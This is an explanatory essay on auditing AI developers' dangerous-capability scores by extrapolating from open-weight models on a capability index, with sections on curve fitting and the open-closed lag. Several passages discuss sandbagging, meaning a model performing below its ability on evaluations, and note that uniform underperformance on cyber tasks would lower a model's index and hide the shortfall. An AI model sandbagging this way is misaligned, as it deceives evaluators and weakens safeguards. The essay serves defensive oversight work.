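# Predicting closed models' dangerous capabilities from weaker open-weight models: the capability gap and the extrapolation error

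## Using open-weight models to check developers' dangerous-capability scores

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for skills that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or troubleshooting work with dangerous pathogens. The companies mostly run these tests themselves and decide what to publish. An outsider who doubts a published score usually can't rerun the test under the same conditions. But the outsider can run the test on models that anyone can download, estimate what score a model of a given general ability should get, and see whether the company's figure fits. Because downloadable models trail the strongest private ones, the outsider has to extrapolate beyond the models tested.

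### Why a reported score might be too low

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of skills that could cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the usual subjects: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI research that runs without people. The result, a dangerous-capability score, has consequences, because developers have written safety plans that call for stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain level. A model that hides its skills during testing could therefore reach the public with too few safeguards, which is the worry behind *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). ("Sandbagging" is the field's word for a model performing below its real ability.)

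A high dangerous-capability score can force a developer to delay a model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal tests of Astra, an unreleased model, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The company's own framework then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed the critical rating, its first for any model, in *Path to Astra*. By then, it had spent several weeks delaying parts of Astra's development and release.

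A lower score would have avoided the delay. A developer might train a model to do badly on such tests so that it looks less capable. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) raises this possibility but leaves it out of scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a "structural conflict of interest" in companies judging their own models, and pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. OpenAI did report Astra's high score, which counts in its favour. But we can't tell from one candid report how common candour is, because an understated score would have caused no delay and no announcement.

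A score can come out low even if nobody lies, because it depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, token budget or training. (A token is a fragment of a word, and the token budget caps how much text the model may process on a task.) Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods. Testers can prompt a version of the model that does not refuse requests and surround it with useful software, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the dangerous task. A tester who does little of either learns only that the model can do at least as much as it did in the test. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that the large developers elicit too weakly and disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much the weak elicitation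 affects the scores.

Safeguards also make the scores harder to interpret. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, most companies report results from before or after they add safeguards, but seldom both. If a company reports only the later score, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards are blocking it.

### The check in four steps

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through its developer's interface. The check uses the first kind to judge reports about the second:

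1. Run the developer's dangerous-capability test on a range of open-weight models, with strong elicitation.
2. Place each of those models on a general capability index, which gives every model one number estimated from many benchmarks.
3. Fit a curve that gives the expected dangerous-capability score at each point on the index.
4. Find the closed model's place on the index, read off the expected score, and compare it with the score the developer reported.

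The open-weight models from step 1 form the calibration set. The calibration range is the span of the index from the weakest of these models to the strongest.

This check is a proposal, and no auditor appears to have run all four steps, though each borrows from existing work. For step 2, the research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch also publishes an S-shaped curve for each benchmark in the index, showing the expected score at a given ECI, which is step 3 applied to ordinary tests. An earlier paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), combined twelve benchmarks into one capability score per model. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and many tests presented as measures of safety correlated closely with it. *Safetywashing* aimed to expose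 safety benchmarks that merely measure ability, but the same correlation is useful for this check.

Step 4 also resembles existing work. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses a capability index to forecast the length of task that closed models can finish, as estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. The closest to a real audit is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in cyber skill, and sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

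In that exercise, unlike in the four-step check, Epoch plotted scores against release dates instead of general capability and looked for overstatement. It also took many of its data points from developers' own reports, which an auditor who distrusts those reports would want to avoid. Developers also have a motive to report high scores, not just low ones, because a frightening cyber score can be good advertising.

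The check requires access to the dangerous-capability test and a fair index value for the closed model. Outsiders can run Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, but OpenAI's fifteen simulated networks for cyberattack are internal, so nobody outside can build a calibration set on them. Developers also like their general benchmark results to look good, and Epoch acknowledges that they may pick the flattering ones, which is why it also runs its own tests. An inflated index value would raise the expected dangerous-capability score and make an honestly reported score look suspiciously low.

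### Why open-weight models serve as calibration data

The alternative is to test closed models directly, which outside evaluators do on terms the developers set. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers complained of getting days instead of weeks before a release, and researchers often had to share one connection with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

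Auditors can also suddenly lose access to a closed model. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it had to cut off every customer's access to both, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An auditor partway through testing either model would have had to stop.

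Auditors can test an open-weight model without asking its developer for permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023, describes open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* as a base that providers cannot change or withdraw. An auditor can use the same prompts, tools and token budget for every model in the calibration set, and a second auditor can repeat the tests a year later on identical weights.

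Refusals interfere less with tests of open-weight models. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model sometimes refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. The nonprofit SaferAI met no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, tasks in offensive cyber and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fewer refusals are bad for public safety, but they make the measurement more accurate because the score reflects what the model can do.

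The biggest advantage of open weights may be that anyone who holds them can fine-tune the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, further training brought out the full ability of models that had learned to underperform, while prompting alone was unreliable.

Repeating a test is also cheap with open-weight models. One long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices. AISI estimated that the same attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with the DeepSeek model would cost about $12.

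None of this helps unless the auditor tests the open-weight models thoroughly. AISI made no special effort at elicitation and warns that its results probably understate these models' capabilities slightly. That is a small flaw when comparing release dates, but it is more serious for the four-step check, because weak elicitation of the calibration set lowers the whole curve and makes a developer's low score look normal.

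### Inside and outside the calibration range

Suppose an auditor has tested five open-weight models. All the numbers here are invented.

| Open-weight model | General capability index | Dangerous-capability score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 10% |
| B | 135 | 18% |
| C | 140 | 30% |
| D | 145 | 45% |
| E | 150 | 62% |

An S-shaped curve fits these points closely. The calibration range runs from 130 to 150.

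Now suppose a developer publishes a score for a closed model, X, which sits at 142 on the index. The curve predicts a score of about 36%. This is interpolation, which means estimating a value between points that the auditor has observed. Models C and D sit on either side of X and constrain the estimate. If the developer reports 20%, that would mean X does worse than C, a weaker model, and no reasonable change to the curve would make that result look normal.

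A second closed model, Y, is at 158, so the auditor must extrapolate by extending the curve beyond the last observed point. The extended curve gives about 83%, which is 13 percentage points above the 70% the developer reports. The reported score is still higher than that of any model in the table, and nothing in the table contradicts it. The developer may have tested half-heartedly, or the curve may flatten after 150.

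Real checks would mostly resemble the case of Y. The most capable models on AISI's tests have consistently been closed. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points, the distance from E to Y. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rated the model's overall ability as level with that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

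Two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever recorded. The developers' reports on those two models were the ones most worth checking that spring, but AISI cautions that its results for open-weight models cannot be used to predict whether later open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

Some closed models fall inside the range, such as older ones and the smaller, cheaper ones that developers sell alongside their best. The auditor can also wait until an open-weight model catches up with Y and then interpolate, but by then the public will have been using Y for months.

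### Three quantities to keep apart

The index gap is the distance in index points between the strongest open-weight model and the closed model being examined. For Y, it is 8. The gap measures how far the auditor has to extend the curve, but it does not by itself determine how wrong the extension will be.

Statistical error arises because five models with slightly noisy scores give only an approximate estimate of the curve's steepness. The resulting error in a prediction grows with distance from the middle of the calibration set, which is 140 in the example. X is 2 points from the middle and Y is 18, so a given mistake in steepness moves the estimate for Y nine times as far as the estimate for X on the log-odds scale, where an S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. An auditor can calculate this error and reduce it by testing more models.

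Error from a change in the relationship is harder to handle. If the line becomes half as steep above 150, an honest score for Y would be about 73%, only 3 points above the reported 70%. If it becomes twice as steep, an honest score would be about 93%, which is 23 points above the reported score. The five models in the table fit both cases equally well, because none of them is above 150.

The relationship might also differ between open-weight and closed models at the same index value. Epoch AI notes some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would inflate those models' index values. Testing more open-weight models, more often, would narrow the auditor's calculated margin of error but wouldn't solve either of these problems.

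## The capability index and the curve fitted to it

The general capability index and the curve the auditor fits to it use nearly the same formula. The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had taken different exams.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind the formula, explains each exam answer by two numbers: the student's ability and the question's difficulty. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions:

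p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that the AI model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. Neither θ nor δ can be observed directly, so both are estimated by finding the values that best fit the record of solved and failed tasks. Only the difference between θ and δ enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary and an ability score is meaningful only relative to another score.

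CAISI reports models' abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, defined as p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it solves the task. This roughly matches the usual Elo convention, in which 400 points multiply the odds by 10, so 200 points multiply them by √10, or about 3.2.

In May 2026 the scores were 1260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Take a task of difficulty 800, which the DeepSeek model solves half the time, at odds of 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points higher, so its odds are 10^(199/400), or about 3.1, which is a 76% chance. GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher, with odds of about 14 and a 93% chance. The same arithmetic works for a much harder task:

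| Task difficulty | DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | Opus 4.6 (999) | GPT-5.5 (1260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 1260 | 7% | 18% | 50% |

The 261-point ability gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 gives GPT-5.5 a lead of 17 percentage points on the easier task and 32 on the harder one. Because the percentage gap varies by task, the rest of the method uses odds. Each ability score has a 95% margin of error of 27 or 28 points. If those errors are independent, Opus 4.6's threefold advantage in odds over the DeepSeek model has a 95% range of about 2.5 to 3.9.

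The index depends on which benchmarks go into it. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. On that basis, DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, roughly eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appears to match Opus 4.6. The two estimates differ by about 200 points, so using the higher one would triple the odds of success that an auditor expects on any given task.

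### Joining benchmarks of different steepness

CAISI's formula applies to single tasks, not to benchmark averages. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. GPT-5.5's odds of success were therefore 2.9 times those of Opus 4.6, while the gap between their index scores implies 4.5 times on any single task. Averaging normally shrinks the ratio somewhat, because a benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve or both nearly always fail.

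Outsiders often have nothing but averages to work with. The ECI therefore uses a formula with one more parameter, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small gain in capability takes a model from solving few of them to solving most of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

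| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to climb from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The slope α determines how much an index gap matters. A gap of 8 points multiplies the odds by exp(8α), which is 1.9 for a test with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's and 5.4 for one with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's. An auditor could tolerate 8 points of extrapolation on the first kind of test, but on the second a small error in the curve would seriously distort the prediction.

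Benchmarks can be put on one scale because some models have been tested on more than one of them. If one model has been tested only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one, a third model's scores on both show how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty. This overlap can be thin. The data that Ho and colleagues used covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but held only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Because all the models and benchmarks are fitted together, new results can change a model's ECI even when nobody has retested that model. An auditor should therefore use one edition of the index throughout.

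*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses principal component analysis to measure capability instead. This method treats each AI model as a point in space, with one coordinate for its score on each benchmark. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. A model's position along the first direction is its first capability score. Among 77 open models, the first direction accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

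The team then used a logistic curve to predict results on harder tests from these capability scores. Ordinary scaling laws relate performance to the computing power used in training, usually within one family of models. Ruan and colleagues called theirs "observational" because they used existing models from many families instead of training new ones. They hypothesized that families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability, but that models with the same capability get the same results on harder tests, regardless of family. The four-step check relies on the second part of this hypothesis when it applies a curve fitted to open-weight models to a closed one.

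Principal component analysis works well when the table of scores is nearly complete, and Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of theirs. The method also treats each benchmark score as a linear function of capability, an assumption that fails as scores approach 100%. The ECI's approach is better suited to the data available on current models, which have missing scores and some saturated benchmarks.

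### The curve for dangerous-capability scores

Once every open-weight model has an index value x, the auditor fits the expected dangerous-capability score p:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b·x)))

In log-odds, or logits, this is a straight line:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·x

The parameter b sets the curve's steepness. Each extra index point multiplies the odds of success by exp(b). The parameter a shifts the curve left or right, but it is hard to interpret by itself because it is the logit of the expected score at index zero, far below any model of interest. The ratio −a/b is more useful because it is the index value at which the expected score is 50%. In the ECI's notation, b is the slope α and −a/b is the difficulty D.

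For the five invented models of the previous section, a straight line fitted to the logits has intercept a ≈ −19.6 and slope b ≈ 0.134. Each index point raises the odds by about 14%, and ten points nearly quadruple them. The curve reaches 50% at an index of about 146. For the closed model Y, whose index is 158, a + b·x is about 1.6, which corresponds to the 83% given earlier.

Points near 0% or 100% add little to this fit. On a 40-task test such as Cybench, a model that solves 21 tasks instead of 20 moves up by 0.10 on the logit scale, while a model that solves two instead of one moves up by 0.72. At this steepness, 0.72 corresponds to more than 5 index points, and one lucky attempt could account for the whole difference. A model that solves none has no finite logit. A proper fit therefore weights each score by p(1 − p), which gives a score of 2% about a thirteenth of the weight of a score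 of 50%.

CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end hacking tasks from the security firm Irregular, illustrates the problem. In the results that Epoch AI collected, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. An auditor who had only the two zeros would know that scores start to rise somewhere above those models' capability level, but not where or how steeply. Scores near the top of the scale cause a similar problem. Several of the tests that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, and the gap between the two models became clear only with newer, harder tests.

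A curve fitted mostly to failing models may also be biased. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. An auditor whose curve had the same bias would predict too low a score for a strong closed model and might accept a report that understated the model's score.

### Floors, ceilings and scoring rules

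The plain logistic curve runs from 0% to 100%, but many tests don't. Random guessing earns 25% on four-option questions. At the other end, some tasks are broken or impossible. Two more parameters, a floor c and a ceiling d, allow for this:

p = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−(a + b·x)))

With a floor c and a ceiling d, the straight-line form becomes ln((p − c)/(d − p)) = a + b·x. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses only the floor. Epoch AI adjusts for both when it prepares scores for the ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, contained errors, so a score of 57% counts as full marks.

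Ceilings on cyber tests are often guesses. In ExploitGym, models try to exploit 898 real software vulnerabilities, but its developers estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the required kind of attack. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65% and found in its own analysis that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

An extrapolated score can be more sensitive to the assumed ceiling. Suppose that 15% of the tasks in the invented example are impossible, so the ceiling is 85%. Refitting the curve with that ceiling lowers the expected score for Y from 83% to 76%, so Y's reported 70% is 6 points short instead of 13. The expected score for X, the closed model inside the calibration range, barely changes, from 36% to 37%. Both curves pass within 1.5 percentage points of the scores of all five open-weight models. On a 40-task test, chance alone moves a middling score by about 8 points, so an auditor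 couldn't use the scores to tell which curve is right. Someone would have to check which tasks are solvable.

Even the choice of an S-curve is partly a convention. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which accounted for 86.8% of the variation in the benchmark data, against 86.4% for the S-curve. A good fit in the middle of the data is therefore weak evidence about the shape beyond it.

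The auditor must also use the developer's scoring rule. OpenAI counts one of its simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that has a 20% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt would pass under that rule 97% of the time. An auditor who plotted single-attempt scores for open-weight models against OpenAI's 16-attempt scores would be comparing different quantities.

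### Whether one index is enough

This approach assumes that a single number captures most of what matters about a model. Benchmark results are surprisingly well correlated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so mathematics results correlate with coding results nearly as well as with other mathematics results. Ho and colleagues' single capability number accounted for 81% of the variation, on average, in benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

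The prediction errors follow a pattern, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness". This pattern matters for the check because exploiting software is close to coding. A developer that concentrates on images could report an honest cyber score that falls below the curve. Epoch AI also warns that narrowly specialized models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field, in which case the auditor would expect too low a score there.

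Kearns used 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks to test the single factor's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. In a standard factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. This factor correlated with the number of parameters, and Kearns concluded that it was mostly a stand-in for size. When Kearns included size as a separate cause and converted the scores to logits, the dominant factor split into factors explaining 41%, 36% and 14%.

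Kearns attributes the improvement to separating size from capability. But converting the percentages to logits without the size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The large general factor may therefore be dominant partly because the analysis used raw percentages. Size also doesn't explain everything the tasks have in common, because the average correlation between them fell only from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size.

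Kearns also tested prediction on tasks left out of the fit. The new method had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for the principal-component method of Ruan and colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant. Predicting from parameter count alone gave a much larger error of 3.56. Both of the better methods used five capability dimensions, so the comparison doesn't show whether one would have been enough. None of the 19 tasks involved hacking or pathogens.

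An auditor can use an index that partly measures size, as long as size and dangerous skill rise together. The two are less likely to rise together when a developer trains a model heavily for one skill. A second index for coding would help in principle, but the auditor would struggle to estimate two slopes from only a handful of open-weight models. An easier precaution is to fit one index and then check whether the models above the curve are also unusually good at coding.

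The direct evidence on hazardous skills dates from 2024, when Ren and colleagues correlated their general capability score with several hazard-related benchmarks. Among chat models, the correlation with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, was 0.87 for biology, 0.86 for chemistry and 0.87 for cybersecurity. The paper reports these figures with a minus sign because it scores more hazardous knowledge as less safety. The correlation with the exploit test in CyberSecEval 2, a suite of cybersecurity tests, was only 0.49.

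Knowledge of dangerous subjects thus followed general ability closely, while practical exploitation followed it much more loosely. Noise in the exploit test may explain part of the difference, but the result is still discouraging because developers' current cyber evaluations look more like the exploit test than the quiz. Another test in the suite measured whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks. More capable chat models refused more often, so an auditor who mistook this test for a measure of skill would fit a curve that slopes the wrong way.

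### When the index contains the test

A general index may include the benchmark under audit. Epoch AI lists Cybench and ExploitBench among the ECI's 59 benchmarks, and it classes Cybench scores as reported by developers. A score that an auditor doubts could therefore have contributed to the model's index value. Cyber tests carry a fifth of the weight in CAISI's index. The overlap is greatest in the Cyber ECI, and an auditor who used it in place of the general index would be predicting cyber scores from cyber scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch added 34 cyber benchmarks for this index because the general pool contains almost none.

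This overlap makes the fit look tighter than it is, because part of the correlation is a test's correlation with itself. It also hides shortfalls. If a model deliberately does badly on every cyber task, its index value falls, which lowers its expected cyber score and shrinks the gap that should have alerted the auditor. With a fifth of the weight on cyber, roughly a fifth of the shortfall (in logits) would disappear. The share is probably larger for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, and scores that high contain so little information that the other four domains, including cyber, largely determine the index value.

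The solution is to exclude tests of the predicted capability from the index. Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from their index before predicting arithmetic tasks, because keeping it would have made the prediction trivial. An auditor can likewise drop every cyber benchmark and refit the index before fitting the curve. For the ECI, this removes very few of the 59 benchmarks and should reduce precision only slightly.

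Coding benchmarks should stay in the index, even though coding and hacking overlap. Developers want customers to see strong coding results, so a model with an understated hacking score would probably still have a high index value, and the mismatch between the two would remain visible.

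## How far open-weight models trail, in months and in index points

In 2026, published estimates put the strongest open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. Most of the spread comes from differences in how "behind" is defined and which benchmarks are used. For the four-step check, the auditor needs the gap in index points, not months. That gap averaged about 8 ECI points in early 2026 and ranged from roughly 5 to 11.5 points between January and August.

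Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model can finish, as METR measures it. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

### The published estimates

In 2024, Epoch AI put the lag at about a year. It made new estimates with the ECI in October 2025 and May 2026. CAISI published a figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Also that month, Ihle (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. In September, Mozilla used METR's task lengths to produce an estimate, which Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The latest figure, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company.

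| Estimate | What it covers | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months, 7 points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Partly non-public benchmarks in five domains | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, 8 points |
| Ihle, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public ones, 8–10 on private ones |
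| Mozilla, September 2026 | Trends in data up to September 1 | METR task length | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

The rows measure different things, so they can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Even Epoch AI's two ECI estimates are hard to compare, because one is an average over almost three years and the other over five months. The May estimate's 90% interval, 7 to 11 points, also includes the October estimate.

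Trend lines fitted to a single measure have not been reliable either. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to the lag on one benchmark and projected that it would reach zero around December 3, 2026, but warned that one benchmark might not fully represent the gap. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Mozilla calculates that the task length open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

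### Backward and forward lag

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.60 in the May edition of the ECI. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on November 18, 2025, and scored 153.45. K2.6's backward lag is the time between the two releases, which is 153 days, or 5.0 months.

A closed model's forward lag is the time until an open-weight model reaches its level. GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025 and scores 150.00 by definition. In the May edition, the first open-weight model to pass it was K2.6, 256 days later, so GPT-5's forward lag is 8.4 months.

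This forward lag depends on a very small difference in scores. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as the next-best open model. GLM-5.1 came out 13 days before K2.6 and scored 149.94 in the May edition, just short of GPT-5. In the data that Epoch AI used in September, after refitting the index, GLM-5.1 has 150.85 and K2.6 has 151.00. GLM-5.1 is then the first open model to pass GPT-5, and the forward lag drops to 8.0 months. K2.6's backward lag stays at 5.0 months.

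The same September data give both lags for other pairs of models:

| Closed model | First open-weight model to reach its level | Forward lag of the closed model | Backward lag of the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | 7.2 months | 3.3 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9.4 months | 5.7 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 8.0 months | 4.6 months |
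| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 7.9 months | 4.4 months |

The forward lag is longer in every row because capability rises in steps. An open-weight model usually lands between two closed ones, and the backward lag counts from the stronger, more recent one, while the forward lag counts from a weaker, older one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 also notes that counting from the next closed model above or below biases the result one way or the other. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both groups and compare those, but acknowledges that the result then depends on the choice of line and that a line hides sudden changes. Epoch AI's frontier trend line reaches K2.6's score at the end of August 2025, which puts K2.6 about 7.6 months behind.

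An auditor can use the backward lag to find the age of the best closed models that today's calibration range can cover. The forward lag is how long the auditor would have to wait for a newly released closed model to fall inside that range. On the ECI, that wait has been seven to nine months for these four models.

Nobody can know the forward lag for the newest closed models until open-weight models match them. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) gives an example from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and eleven months later no open-weight model had matched its advance on that benchmark, so its forward lag was known only to exceed eleven months. An average lag that leaves out closed models not yet matched will be too short.

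### Why 8 points is more than four months

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At this rate, an 8-point gap equals about 6.9 months of progress. Yet Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 puts the gap at 8 points and only four months.

The main reason is that Epoch AI defines catching up generously. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available on that day. To test this, it drew many random resamples of its benchmark scores and refitted the index to each. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits.

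This rule is a reasonable way to measure how long ago the frontier was clearly ahead of today's open-weight models. But noisier scores make it harder to show that a closed model is better, which shortens the measured lag. This is awkward for an auditor, because a poorly measured open-weight model can seem closer to the frontier than a well-measured one of equal ability.

When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six months is within the margin of error of the 6.9-month figure, since the interval of 7 to 11 points converts to 6.0 to 9.4 months. The October 2025 estimate has a similar mismatch between its reported lag of three months and its gap of 7 points. Gaining 7 points would take six months at 14 points a year, and much longer at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without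 reasoning.

Converting the other way, from months to points, would lead an auditor into a more serious mistake. Four months at 14 points a year is 4.7 points, little more than half the 8 points that Epoch AI measured directly. On the curve fitted to the five invented models, extending by 4.7 points multiplies the odds of success by 1.9, while extending by 8 points multiplies them by 2.9. An auditor who used the smaller figure would expect too low a score from the closed model and might fail to notice that its reported score was understated.

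I would not treat Mozilla's 4.4 months as strong independent support for Epoch AI's four, although Tom's Hardware describes the two as being in line. Mozilla used fitted trends, and the comparable figure from the ECI is nearer seven months. The two estimates also differ in index points. If closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, or about 4 ECI points on the rough conversion given earlier, whereas Epoch AI found 8.

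### Public and private benchmarks

The choice of benchmarks can matter even more than the definition of lag. In the clearest case, DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6, about two months behind the frontier, whereas CAISI found it eight months behind.

CAISI's scores show where the two accounts differ. The DeepSeek model did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a test of expert scientific reasoning, and scored 90% to Opus 4.6's 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It fell well behind on the two held-out tests, whose tasks developers could not easily have trained on. It scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 46% to 63% on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

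To help make this comparison fair, CAISI committed to its benchmark suite in advance, ran the DeepSeek model on hardware it rented with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. Even so, the results don't prove that DeepSeek trained on public tests, because the model may be weaker at rewriting software and solving abstract puzzles than at answering science questions.

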